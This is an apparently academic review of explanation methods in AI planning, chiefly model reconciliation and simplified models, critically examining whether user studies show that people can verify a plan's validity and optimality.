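Unlike the 2017 definition, this one includes the user's reasoning, but nobody can calculate Comp_H. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that an exact account would be hard to give, and they know of no psychological model or learning method that would supply the function. They use substitutes, including the time an automated reasoner takes and a user study that compares different simplifications. Using the reasoner's time doesn't require people to reason as well as a planner, but it still assumes that whatever is easier for the planner is also easier for people.

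Comp_H also doesn't measure whether people notice their own failures. It would presumably be infinite for a user who reaches the wrong answer in five seconds, because she hasn't established anything. It is also infinite for a user who gives up, even though that user knows she needs help.

### How far the objection reaches

A defender of model reconciliation could say that people don't compare a plan with every alternative. The commander probably has two or three routes in mind. The version of the method that handles foils fits this case, because the plan only has to be at least as good as those routes.

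With three foils and 12 junctions, she has four routes to add up, or 48 corridors, which she could do in a few minutes. This answers the objection if she only wants to know whether the robot's route is better than the ones she thought of, but it doesn't show that the route is the best one. The best route may be one she didn't think of, and finding such routes is a large part of what planners are for.

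A question can also contain far more foils than it seems to. "Why not turn right at junction 7?" covers half of all the routes, or 2,048 in this building. The system could show her one of them and its cost but, as the book concedes, one example doesn't necessarily explain why all the others are worse. If the system presents that route as the lowest-cost of the 2,048, she has another optimality claim that she can't easily check.

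*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* briefly suggests two ways to allow for users of differing ability. One is to assume that users consider only the K best plans. That would shorten the list, but people are likely to think of familiar plans first, and these may not be the K best. The other is to assume that users are content with a plan that is close to optimal. Most people may well be, but this doesn't make the plan much easier to check, because to confirm that it is within 5% of the best, they still have to know how good the best plan could be.

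A theorem about the worst case doesn't show that ordinary tasks are hard. For example, the Fetch robot's plan is to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. Once the user knows that moving requires a tucked arm, she can see in a few seconds that all four steps are necessary, which proves that no shorter plan exists and the plan is optimal. Here the correction lets her check the plan, so the method does what its definition seems to imply.

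But people have little need for a planner in tasks like this. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* lists electricity grids, air traffic control, mining and underwater robots among the newer uses of planning. It adds that planners can't be expected to produce optimal plans for tasks that involve time and numerical quantities, as many real tasks do. Users would then be trying to confirm that a plan is optimal when the planner itself can't guarantee it. I expect the argument from everyday tasks to hold for short plans and to weaken as people depend more on the planner.

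The definition can also be read more modestly, as a condition that an explanation must meet before anyone could verify the plan. If M′ contains a better route, a careful commander will find it and reject the robot's plan, so a correct optimality check can only succeed if the plan is optimal in M′. This weaker claim is right, and the condition is useful because an explanation that meets it will hold up when a good reasoner examines it.

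The original texts, however, claim more. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* describes a plan as explained once it is optimal in the updated model. Sreedharan and colleagues write that the user then "cannot envisage any better alternatives". But a tired commander can easily envisage one if she adds up the corridors wrongly. She can also overlook a better route that does exist, and then she will be just as satisfied with an explanation that leaves the plan suboptimal in the updated model.

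On the modest reading, the commander might check only the corrections and trust the planner to check that the plan is optimal. That could be sensible, since she would learn why the robot ignored the route she expected, which may be all she wanted. But her confidence that no better route exists would depend on the planner's reliability, and the explanation would not add to that confidence.

### What each approach leaves to the user

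Other approaches to explaining plans, including four that Chakraborti and colleagues survey, leave different checks to the user. A causal-link explanation traces an action's effects through the later steps that need them, up to the goal. An excuse is a change to the task that would make an unsolvable problem solvable, such as adding a whisk to the kitchen. Explanations based on plan properties show which features of a plan force or exclude others. For instance, every route that avoids the stairs might have to pass through the courtyard. A certificate is a formal proof that no plan exists. Chakraborti and colleagues note that certificates can be quite complicated and are not meant for end users.

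All of these approaches take the planning model as given, so the accuracy check always remains, and the table leaves it out.

| Approach | What the user receives | What she still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan summary | A shortened account of the plan, or a few steps from which to work out the rest | Validity of the missing steps; optimality |
| Causal links | The later steps and goals that depend on an action | That nothing undoes an effect before the plan needs it; optimality |
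| Model reconciliation | Corrections to her model | Validity and optimality in the corrected model |
| Comparison with a foil | A plan built around her own suggestion, with its cost | That this plan reflects what she meant; any alternatives she hasn't seen |
| Plan properties | The features that force or exclude one another | That the connection holds for every valid plan |
| Excuse | A change that would make the task solvable | That the task is unsolvable without the change |
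| Simplified model with an example | A smaller model and a sample run through it | That the simplification is fair; the claim itself, in the smaller model |
| Certificate | A formal proof that no plan exists | The proof, for which she will usually need software |

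## How have user studies tested whether people understand plan explanations?

Software can confirm that a plan is optimal in the user's corrected model, but only an experiment can show whether the user can confirm it too. The main experiments on model reconciliation are two small studies, released in 2018 and published in 2019. They appeared under the same main title as the original paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, and three of the four researchers had also helped devise the method. Both studies use a damaged building like the one in the earlier example.

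### Writing explanations for someone else

In Study 1, participants took the role of the robot. They saw the true map, with a start, a goal and a plan, next to a teammate's map that had rubble in the wrong places. For each of 12 plans, they had to mark changes on the teammate's map until the plan was correct and optimal on that map. Twelve people received only these instructions, and another ten also had to use as little information as they could. The researchers recruited all 22, aged 18 to 29, through an email to students.

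The group of 12 mostly marked every difference between the two maps, which amounts to a model patch explanation. The group of ten mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The researchers had expected both groups to leave out irrelevant details, and they suggest that the group of 12 included them because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit. Very few people gave a plan patch explanation, which the researchers took as a sign that people prefer complete explanations. But the participants may just have been following the instructions, which asked for a plan that came out optimal, and a plan patch doesn't guarantee that.

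Afterwards, more people agreed that map updates were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many in the first group had added notes of their own. Some notes compared the cost of the plan with the costs of the alternatives. Model reconciliation leaves this comparison to the user, but these participants apparently thought their teammate would want it done for them. Other notes argued only against the few routes that a teammate was likely to think of. A third kind of explanation left out corrections that the teammate could infer from watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor that the map shows as blocked can infer that the corridor is clear. Leaving out such corrections saves effort when the plan is already finished, but it doesn't help a commander who has to approve the plan before the robot carries it out.

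*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites these studies as showing that people understood the explanations and believed they were necessary. The second finding comes from Study 1, where the researchers had told people to explain plans by marking up maps, so it is weak evidence that people would choose this kind of explanation on their own.

### Judging the robot's plans

Study 2 comes closer to testing whether people can check a plan. Its 27 participants, aged 19 to 31, played the commander in a game with the same 12 maps. For each map, the player asked for a plan and saw the robot's route. The player then judged whether it was optimal or merely adequate, asked for an explanation, or passed. Explanations appeared as changes to the player's map.

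| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct judgement | +50 |
| Wrong judgement | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Passing | 0 |
| Accepting a plan that the robot can't carry out | −400 |

Players earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $10, and the full $10 bonus required 540 points. A player who asked for all 12 explanations and judged every plan correctly would have scored exactly 540 and still received the full bonus.

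The robot could carry out every plan in the set, so the study can't show whether people would notice an invalid plan. The researchers announced the 400-point penalty only to discourage guessing.

On six of the maps, every player saw the robot's optimal plan. Those who asked for an explanation received one of three kinds at random: minimally complete, model patch or plan patch. On the other six maps, some players saw a different plan, which was either optimal on their own outdated map or a compromise between that map and the robot's.

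The researchers report that the players who asked for explanations were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice", though they give the percentages only in a chart. After a minimally complete or model patch explanation, the correct choice was "optimal". After a plan patch, it was "merely adequate" on maps where another route still looked better than the robot's, even though the robot's plan was in fact optimal. The study therefore measured whether people could work out what followed from their corrected map. Model reconciliation leaves this optimality check to the user, and the result suggests that people can do it on a small map.

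The strength of this evidence depends on how often "optimal" was the right answer. The paper says in one place that a plan patch couldn't prove optimality on four of the 12 maps, but elsewhere it lists five. If there were five, "optimal" was the right answer for 31 of the 36 combinations of map and explanation. If the three kinds of explanation were also equally common on every map, a player who always answered "optimal" without looking at the map would have been right 86% of the time (89% if there were four such maps).

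The plan patches on those five maps are therefore the most informative cases, because a player had to notice the better-looking route. If 27 players each saw the five maps and one in three explanations was a plan patch, there were about 45 opportunities to do so. Players asked for an explanation about 60% of the time when the plan looked suboptimal to them, which leaves roughly 27 judgements. The researchers report that players did well on these too. This is encouraging, but it is a small sample for concluding that people can tell a complete explanation from an incomplete one.

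### When people asked for explanations

About 40% of the time, the players didn't ask for an explanation of a plan that was suboptimal on their map, even though the theory of model reconciliation holds that users need an explanation whenever a plan is suboptimal in their model, and only then. The researchers attribute this mostly to the limits of people's reasoning, which would mean that these players hadn't noticed the better route. The researchers left these players' answers out of the main result, because someone who doesn't ask may be working from a different model than the one the researchers assume. But people who don't notice that they need an explanation are among those a real system would most need to reach.

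Players also asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map. The researchers attribute this to their scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the difficulty of being sure that a route is the best one. Either reason counts against the assumption that people need no explanation when a plan is optimal in their own model.

The players also had a good reason to ask. They knew that the robot's map might differ from theirs, so even a perfect check on their own map couldn't show whether a plan was really optimal. The 2018 version of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* reports that, measured in the robot's model, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 on average, and the plans that looked optimal to the players cost 16. When players asked about a plan that looked optimal to them, they received an empty explanation because nothing on their map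 made the plan look wrong. They could have checked the plan flawlessly and still not known that a route at a third of the cost existed. Checking their map's accuracy would have helped, but the game didn't allow it.

The 2018 version also reports that players fell into two groups, those who asked for explanations most of the time and those who seldom did. It suggests that a robot could learn which group a person belongs to. The figures need some caution because the paper counts 447 plans in total, but 27 players with 12 maps each could have seen only 324.

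Most players said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The study had no comparison group that played without explanations. Trusting the robot was also safe in this game, because it never proposed a route it couldn't take.

The researchers chose a map because people can read one without training. They remark that delivery tasks, in which vehicles move packages between cities, should ideally be evaluated by experts. People can often see which of two routes on a small map is shorter, so checking whether a plan is optimal is about as easy as it can be. Every correction concerned where the rubble was, so the study did not test corrections about what an action requires or does, although many misunderstandings of robots are of that kind.

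### Using a correction

A later study, *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021), did use a delivery task. It compared explanations that used diagrams and animation with text explanations. The task was to move one package between two cities, each with two locations, using trucks and aeroplanes. Aeroplanes could fly only between hubs, and each city had one hub.

Model reconciliation needs a user whose mistaken beliefs are known, so the researchers taught people the mistakes:

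1. Half of the participants received a description that left out the rule about hubs. The other half received a description that put the package in the wrong place.
2. They wrote a plan that worked under this faulty description, with a test button that pointed out errors.
3. They learned that the description contained an error and saw an explanation of it, in visual form or as text.
4. They answered seven questions about the explanation.
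5. They corrected their plan, this time without the test button.

The researchers recruited 200 people online. Thirty failed to write a working plan in the second step and one failed the attention checks, which left 169.

| | Visual | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 86 | 83 |
| Average number of questions right, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| Corrected their plan successfully | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Average time taken by those who succeeded | 203 seconds | 251 seconds |

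The difference in questions answered correctly was small but statistically significant (p = 0.022). The paper gives a sample size of 193 for this test but analyses 169 people, so the exact p-value is uncertain. The other two differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41 and p = 0.48). The gap in successful corrections was larger among participants with a computer science background, 79.3% against 58.5%, but it wasn't significant either (p = 0.12).

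In the two groups together, 57 of 169 people, about one in three, couldn't produce a working plan after hearing about a single error in a task with one package and four locations. Eleven of the 57 had answered at least six of the seven questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these eleven understood the explanation but made typing errors, and that the questions therefore measure understanding better than the corrected plans do. They may be right, but a person could also know that aeroplanes fly only between hubs and not see that the third step of their own plan now fails. Deciding between these interpretations would require looking at the faulty plans.

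The study tests something close to a validity check, because a corrected plan had to work under the true rules but didn't have to be optimal. Participants worked on their own plans throughout and never had to decide whether one of the planner's plans was right.

People corrected the two kinds of error at similar rates. With visual explanations, 67% corrected a plan that broke the rule about hubs and 72% corrected one with the package in the wrong place. With text, both figures were about 63%. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) studied whether people consider some corrections more important than others when the theory treats them as equivalent. Their brief report concludes that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions.

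If people prefer to hear about effects, a robot choosing between two equally short explanations could pick the one that mentions more effects. People would like its explanations more, but might not find them any easier to check, since Zahedi and colleagues studied preferences, and people can prefer an explanation without being better able to use it.

### Explaining what the designer wants

In the studies so far, the robot and the user share the same goal. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) adds a third party, the designer of the robot and its surroundings. In its example, a robot has to reach a flag, and the designer wants the operator to see advertisements along one of the routes. The designer therefore starts the robot facing left and uses boxes to narrow the direct passage. The robot is too wide for the narrowed passage and can only drive in the direction it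 faces, so its best route leads past the advertisements. An ordinary explanation would include the robot's width but not the reason the boxes are there.

Their method extends model reconciliation. It takes the robot's model, the user's model and the plan π, together with a supposed designer's goal G_D and a list of facts that the designer could have changed. The explanation has three parts:

1. Corrections that make π optimal in the user's model. This part is ordinary model reconciliation.
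2. Further corrections, if necessary, after which every optimal plan in the user's model also achieves G_D.
3. A hypothetical change to the facts under the designer's control, after which at least one optimal plan no longer achieves G_D.

In the example, the third part could be that the robot would have taken the direct passage without the boxes. The first two parts always exist because, in the worst case, the system can provide the robot's entire model. The third may not exist, for example if the robot would have passed the advertisements anyway.

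The algorithm looks for the explanation with the fewest changes across all three parts. In tests on 20 problems from five standard domains, this took about 8 to 76 seconds on average, while finding a minimally complete explanation took less than half a second. A further true fact can also make the longer explanations fail, as it can with minimally complete ones.

The third part resembles the faithfulness check in the loan example, because it states what would have happened if the facts had been different. But the method has to be given the designer's goal. Caglar and colleagues expect that a designer with something to hide won't cooperate, so they imagine an outside tool that guesses the goal from what it can observe. Such a tool can show that the boxes force the robot past the advertisements, but not that anyone put the boxes there for that reason.

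The researchers tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, in three groups of 40. One group saw no explanations, one saw explanations of the robot's behaviour, and one saw explanations of both the robot's behaviour and the designer's choices. In each of six scenarios, the robot recommended a route with advertisements, and the participant could accept it or choose another. Each advertisement took a few seconds. The researchers paid everyone the same amount regardless of time, so they assumed people would want to avoid the advertisements.

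In the three scenarios with two routes, people who knew the designer's goal chose the route without advertisements only 18.3% of the time, compared with 55.8% for those who had seen only the robot's explanations. They also trusted both the designer and the robot more. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the designer was 0.65 without explanations, 0.71 with the robot's explanations and 0.77 with the designer's as well. Average trust in the robot was 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81 for the same groups. Satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly between the two groups that received them.

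Participants' comments help explain this. One reasoned that "it was the designer's wish that the robot passed the ads" and that choosing otherwise might mean failing the brief. Another couldn't tell whether the aim was to see the advertisements or to avoid them. Caglar and colleagues conclude that the explanations worked so well that people tried to help the designer, and that losing a few seconds wasn't enough to deter them. They may be right, but people in a paid experiment tend to look for hints about what the experimenter wants, and "the designer's goal is for the robot to pass by the ads" is a strong hint. People may react quite differently to the same sentence about a shopping site.

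The other figure, 55.8%, is only slightly above the 50% expected from choosing between two routes at random. With three routes, people given only the robot's explanations chose the one without advertisements 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. So the robot's explanations probably didn't help people avoid advertisements, while the designer's explanations drew people towards routes that had them.

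The three-route scenarios also include a validity check, which the paper treats as a side result. One route looked short, but the robot couldn't physically take it. Without explanations, people chose that route 45.8% of the time. The robot's explanations, such as that it was too wide for narrow spaces, lowered the figure to 24.2%, and adding the designer's explanations raised it to 30.9%. Explanations clearly helped people reject a route that wouldn't work, but about a quarter of the choices in the best group still ignored a limitation that the participant had just read about.

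### What the measures can detect

These studies tested whether explanations worked in very different ways, and recent studies of plans that involve language models have added more kinds of tests. *PlanGlow* (2025) describes a system that writes study plans for learners. The study's 24 participants rated the system higher than GPT-4o and the tutoring assistant Khanmigo for explaining the reasons behind its recommendations, but not significantly higher for the clarity of its plans or their fit with users' goals. People can evidently think a plan is better explained without thinking the plan itself is much better, but the ratings don't show whether participants would have noticed a bad plan.

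*Mind the Prompt* (2026) tests explanations that a language model adapts to the reader. Participants read 72 explanations and guessed whether each was meant for a non-expert, an expert in the field or an AI expert. They were right 49.8% of the time for a construction task and 62.4% for an agricultural one. Non-expert explanations, which would matter most to the general public, were the hardest to recognize. Recognizing the intended reader is different from understanding the plan, but the paper takes the results as a sign that adapted explanations could help people understand.

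*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a test with higher stakes for its 131 participants. The researchers assigned each person to one of two versions of a planning tool and paid a bonus of up to £5, depending on the value of the best plan that person reached. This measures whether a tool helps people get good plans, but a participant could do well by trying one request after another and leaving all the checking to the planner. The researchers also kept only people who had used the explanations at least once, so the results don't cover those who ignored them.

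| Measure | Example | Check it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction or trust | Search-and-rescue Study 2; Caglar and colleagues; *PlanGlow* | None |
| Preference for one correction over another | Zahedi and colleagues | None |
| Recognizing the intended reader | *Mind the Prompt* | None |
| Questions about the explanation | Kumar and colleagues | None directly, though a reader who can't answer them is unlikely to manage any check |
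| Value of the plan reached | *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* | None directly |
| Correcting one's own plan | Kumar and colleagues | Validity |
| Avoiding a route the robot can't take | Caglar and colleagues | Validity |
| Judging a plan optimal or merely adequate | Search-and-rescue Study 2 | Optimality in the corrected model |

None of these tests measures accuracy or faithfulness. In the search-and-rescue game, every correction was true and the players couldn't look inside the building. To test faithfulness, an experimenter could ask people to predict what the robot will do if the facts change, then change them and check whether the predictions were right. Caglar and colleagues came close to this by asking people how predictable the designer's choices were. The group that had read the designer's explanations gave higher ratings, but nobody had to make a prediction.

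A more direct approach is to plant errors and count how many people catch. Let g be the share of plans that are good, a the share of good plans that people accept, and b the share of bad plans that they accept. The share of correct decisions is then

g·a + (1 − g)(1 − b).

Someone who accepts every plan accepts all the good ones (a = 1) and all the bad ones (b = 1), so their share of correct answers is g, the share of plans that are good. In the search-and-rescue game, "optimal" was the right answer after about 86% of explanations, so accepting everything would have scored about 86%, which could have looked like skill. If half of the plans are bad, the same person is right half the time. The difference a − b is an even better measure of skill, because it is zero for anyone who accepts good and bad plans at the same rate, whatever the mix.

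Each of the four checks needs its own kind of planted error. To test validity, the experimenter could remove the step that unlocks the door. To test optimality, the plan could work but be worse than another route on the corrected map. To test accuracy, the explanation could include rubble that isn't there, and the participant would need a camera or another way to see the area. To test faithfulness, the explanation could include a reason that played no part in the decision, and the participant would need to be able to change the situation and ask for a new plan. The accuracy and faithfulness tests are more expensive to run, which may be why studies tend to leave them out.

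### When the task gets harder

All of these tasks, with one package, a handful of rooms or three possible routes, were too small to require much of the reasoning that makes planners useful. The clearest evidence on difficulty comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), which reports five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. Earlier research had often found that explanations don't reduce overreliance, and some researchers had concluded that people are bad at engaging with them.

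Their results fit this. How often people accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. On hard mazes, people who saw a highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the system's answer. Tracing a highlighted path takes much less work than solving a large maze, but it saves little work on an easy one.

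In a simplified form of this argument, a person checks a plan only if

(1 − p)·L > c,

where p is how likely she thinks it is that the plan is right, L is what she loses by accepting a wrong one, and c is the cost of checking. In the search-and-rescue game, a wrong judgement scored 70 points less than a correct one. A player who expected 86% of the plans to be optimal would have gained about 10 points per map from a perfect check, or just under 20 cents if the bonus is spread evenly over the points. That is worth a few seconds of looking at a small map. It isn't worth the 11 hours of comparing every route in the building with 12 junctions.

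A real commander has more at stake, but higher stakes help only if she is able to do the check. If the choices at the junctions depend on each other, she may try hard for an hour and still not know whether the route is the best one.

This fits with Fok and Weld's argument, also from 2023, that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain why people often don't check, and Fok and Weld describe the explanations that make checking easy enough to be worthwhile. But nobody in the maze experiments had to show that the highlighted path was the shortest. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations of plans will help people catch those that don't work, but will help much less with plans that work but are less efficient than they could be.

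Part of the 2025 designer study supports the first half of this prediction, although the researchers didn't set out to test it. Once people knew that the robot was too wide for a passage, they could see that the route would fail, and they chose it about half as often. The rest of the study shows that a fact people can check isn't always enough. People who learned why the boxes were there had more information than anyone else, but some were unsure whose goal they were supposed to serve, and nobody can say which plan is better without a goal.

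Explanations might also help people judge a robot's later plans. Search-and-rescue Study 2 couldn't detect this benefit because players moved to a new map each time, and corrections to the old map were no longer useful.

The second half of the prediction has not yet been tested. An experimenter could take the search-and-rescue game, increase the number of junctions from three to 12, and make half of the plans worse than the best route on the corrected map. If Fok and Weld are right, people should still notice blocked corridors at every size, since they only have to follow the route, but they should get worse at noticing a better route, until they do little better than chance. If they didn't get worse, the assumption that users can check whether a plan is optimal would be much better supported than it is now. The experiment would also give a baseline for methods that simplify the model before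 showing it to people, which aim to keep c low as the task grows.

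## Can a simplified model make a plan checkable?

If people can't check a plan against the full planning model, a system could give them a smaller model that makes the answer easier to see. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, the 2025 paper that defined the inferential gap, turns this idea into a general method. Its running example is the robot chef that can't bake a cake because the kitchen has no whisk.

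The chef's actions can have more than one outcome. Mixing produces good batter half the time, batter with bubbles a quarter of the time, and no batter otherwise. The chef therefore needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might end up in. An ordinary plan is the simple case where every action has one outcome.

### From a question to a smaller model

Sreedharan and colleagues treat every question as a contrast between what the system proposes and a set of alternatives. When the user asks "why can't you bake the cake?", the system proposes nothing, and the alternatives are all possible policies.

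The system then finds the explanatory criterion, a claim about the model that settles the question. There are three kinds:

- No policy costs less than X.
- No policy has any chance of reaching the goal.
- No policy reaches the goal with a probability above X.

The chef claims that no policy has any chance of producing a cake. An optimality check tests the claim that no policy has a lower cost than the plan. All these claims are about every possible policy.

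To make the claim easier to check, the system simplifies the model in up to four ways.

| Simplification | What it does | In the chef's model |
|---|---|---|
| State abstraction | Deletes chosen facts from every precondition and effect | Facts about arm movements disappear. Without the fact about bubbles, the two kinds of batter become one outcome with a probability of 0.75 |
| Determinization | Turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action that the robot can choose | The robot can choose for mixing to succeed |
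| Decomposition | Replaces the goal with something the robot must achieve on the way to it | The goal becomes having batter |
| Local approximation | Leaves out parts of the model that don't matter to the question | An industrial mixer that works only in a cake factory disappears |

The aim is to find the simplified model in which the claim holds and takes the user the least effort to establish. As in model reconciliation, trying every combination would be very slow. The paper's faster search works like this:

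1. Start with a model that contains only the facts in the goal.
2. Add as few facts as possible until the claim holds.
3. If several models of that size work, keep the one with the lowest estimated effort.
4. Try determinization, decomposition and local approximation in turn, and keep each one if the claim still holds.

In the chef's case, the search might begin with "cake baked" as the only fact. Baking then has no preconditions, so the robot can bake the cake immediately. Adding "has batter" doesn't prevent this, because mixing still has no preconditions. Adding "has whisk" rules out ordinary mixing, but the robot can still use the industrial mixer. Once the search adds "in a cake factory", the robot has no way to make batter and the claim holds.

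The user may still not see why the claim holds, even in a model this small, so the system adds an explanatory witness, further information that demonstrates the claim. It can be a proof, an example, or a counterfactual, such as a kitchen with a whisk in which baking works. The chef's witness is an example, a trace in which the robot tries to make batter and gets stuck at the mixing step.

A trace of one failed attempt does not by itself prove the claim that every attempt fails. It is convincing here because the small model allows only one way to make batter. If the model allowed five, the user would need to see all five fail or have a reason to dismiss the other four. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that exact, readable proofs are very hard to produce. In the earlier research they review, most explanations that offer a proof leave out steps, for example by giving the cost of each alternative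 without showing how it was calculated.

### What a simplification has to preserve

So far, nothing stops the system from presenting a tiny model that has little to do with the real kitchen, and Sreedharan and colleagues compare such an explanation to a lie. Their safeguard is a condition called soundness. If M is the full model, f(M) the simplified one and κ the claim, the simplification is sound for κ if

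f(M) ⊨ κ implies M ⊨ κ.

The paper proves that its versions of all four simplifications are sound for all three kinds of claim, meaning that a claim that holds in the simplified model also holds in the full one. The proofs rest on the same idea, that a simplification never makes the task harder, so it can't raise the cost of reaching the goal or lower the chance of success. For example, if the robot can't make batter even when mixing never fails, it can't bake a cake in the real kitchen.

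The travel task from the paper's user study shows how much work a simplified model can save. The full model has 11 actions, four of them with uncertain outcomes, and covers a trip from home to boarding a flight. The user asks why the trip can't take an hour. In the simplified model, every uncertain step goes well and the traveller only has to reach the terminal. She could take a taxi to the downtown station in 15 minutes, but that would use up the only voucher she has, which she needs for the shuttle to the terminal. Otherwise she has to walk to the nearer station (15 minutes), catch a train (25), ride it downtown (50) and take the shuttle (15), which comes to 105 minutes. Even this easier trip takes more than an hour, so no policy in the full model can get her onto the flight within an hour. A reader can follow that argument in about a minute.

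Other claims depend on the details that a simplification removes. In the building with 12 junctions, suppose that taking the shorter corridor at every junction gives a route that takes 60 units. As before, fetching the key at junction 3 adds 2 units and opening the door at junction 9 saves 5, so the best route takes 57. If the system deletes the key from the model, the door no longer needs one. The commander can then check each junction separately, but the 12 comparisons show only that no route takes less than 55 units, not that 57 is the minimum.

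The commander now knows that the robot's route, at 57, is within 4% of the best possible, but not that it is optimal. To prove that, the system has to put the key back in the model, and the commander has to compare the routes that fetch it with the routes that don't. With a dozen such links between junctions, the simplest model that supports the claim might be nearly as hard to reason about as the original.

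A model that makes the task easier also can't be used to show that a plan works, because it may leave out a precondition that the plan violates. Suppose the user reads the chef's explanation and buys a whisk. In the simplified model, the robot can now make batter every time. The real robot still fails to make batter in a quarter of its attempts, and its arm might not reach the bowl. The user should therefore check that the plan is valid in the full model, and use the simplified model only to check that no better plan exists. This division is reasonable because validity is usually easier to check.

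Soundness stops the simplified model from making the robot look less capable than it is, so users won't accept a false claim that something is impossible. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that soundness keeps an explanation from giving people unwarranted trust in the system, but it doesn't stop users from expecting too much of the robot. The paper partly addresses this by requiring the system to tell users that the model is a simplification and, where possible, how it differs from the full one.

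### How people did with simplified models

For the 2025 study, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 180 people online for the travel task and divided them into six groups of 30. Everyone read a dialogue in which a system estimated how long the trip would take and explained why it couldn't take an hour. One group read an explanation that used all four simplifications, four groups read explanations that each left one out, and the last group read an explanation that used the full model. Every explanation included one sample trace as a witness.

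Participants then had to choose which of five options would speed up the trip. Two were correct. One required them to understand the current plan, and the other to reason about a different starting state. They had 15 minutes, and the two fastest people in a group to get everything right earned a $5 bonus. The researchers excluded anyone who ran out of time or failed a question about the instructions.

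| Explanation | Length in characters | Chose a correct option | Average time | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 238 s | 85% |
| Without determinization | 1,805 | 23 of 27 (85%) | 281 s | 81% |
| Without local approximation | 2,274 | 24 of 27 (89%) | 370 s | 81% |
| Without decomposition | 2,429 | 17 of 24 (71%) | 249 s | 67% |
| Without state abstraction | 3,211 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 300 s | 67% |
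| Full model | 4,596 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 394 s | 90% |

Among people who chose at least one correct option, those who saw the fully simplified model took about 40% less time than those who saw the full model (p = 0.0004).

The study measured accuracy as well as ratings, but simplification didn't clearly improve accuracy. Of the 30 people recruited to each group, 22 (73%) answered correctly with the simplified model and 18 (60%) with the full one. Sreedharan and colleagues call this drop drastic, but a difference of four people in groups of this size could easily be chance. They also excluded nine people from the full-model group and only three from the other, and among those who remained, the share of correct answers was slightly higher with the full model. Counting everyone recruited is fairer, because people who run out of time may well be the ones who struggled most.

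The time saved may also be mostly reading time. The full explanation was about 3,100 characters longer, or roughly 500 words. Most people need two minutes or more to read that much, and the two groups' times differed by 156 seconds. Length doesn't seem to explain everything, because the group without local approximation had much less text to read than the group without state abstraction but took longer. But that difference could also be due to chance.

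The most satisfied group was also the slowest. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the long explanation may have impressed people, and they take this as further evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

The claim that the trip couldn't take an hour was true in every group, so the study doesn't show whether people would have rejected a false one. An experimenter could remove the shuttle's voucher requirement for half the participants. A taxi and the shuttle would then reach the terminal in 30 minutes, and the experimenter could count how many people still accepted that getting there takes more than an hour.

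### Does the effort function track human effort?

The framework estimates human effort partly by a solver's running time and the length of the model's description. In Sreedharan and colleagues' computer tests, changes in these two measures did not always match. For one set of unsolvable problems, simplification cut the solver's time from 60 seconds to less than 2 but shortened the description by only 20% on average, so a person reading the problems would probably not notice much improvement. For a set of driving problems, simplification shortened the description by 88% but about doubled the solver's time, which stayed under a second.

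A worse explanation can even get a lower score. Local approximation removes the industrial mixer because the robot can never be in a cake factory. Taken literally, this rule would also remove ordinary mixing, because the robot can never have a whisk. The remaining model would still contain no way to make batter, and a solver would finish with it even sooner, but the explanation wouldn't mention the whisk, which is the one thing the user needs to know about. The paper's own example does keep the whisk.

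The search also prioritizes state abstraction, since deleting a fact halves the number of possible states. But in the user study, leaving out local approximation slowed people down more than leaving out state abstraction did, and the group without decomposition was the least accurate. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that computational intuitions alone aren't enough to determine which simplifications are most useful.

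The study shows that one heavily simplified explanation was faster to use than the full model, but it doesn't show that the effort function can predict which of two simplified models people will find easier. Testing that would require comparing the function's estimates with people's times and errors on many pairs of models. The search can also be slow. For one set of air travel problems, it took more than three hours on average, while the solver needed about nine minutes for the original problem.

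### Matching the model to the user

How much detail a person needs depends on what they already know. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, estimate that knowledge from the person's question. In their example, a rover on Mars has to collect a rock sample, but first returns to its lander to recharge. An operator who knows nothing about the battery asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock, while an engineer asks why it doesn't go there and recharge from its solar cells.

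The system considers versions of the rover's model with different sets of facts deleted. If the user's suggestion would work in a version, that version might be what the user has in mind. The system takes the simplest of these versions and looks for the smallest set of facts that, when restored, makes the suggestion fail in all of them. It then tells the operator that sampling requires a battery level above 75%, and the engineer that the solar panels aren't active.

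The system doesn't need to know exactly which version the user believes. Restoring a fact can only make the task harder, so a suggestion that fails in the simplest versions also fails in the more detailed ones, and keeps failing as the user learns more. In the damaged building, by contrast, one true fact about a hole in the wall invalidated a minimally complete explanation.

The method also works for users with mistaken beliefs, because the system explains everything about each fact it brings in, including which actions need it and which change it. Explanations can therefore be longer than in ordinary model reconciliation, since the user may already know some of this information. But in one rover problem, two changes to the user's model were enough, while explaining every deleted fact would have taken 55 changes.

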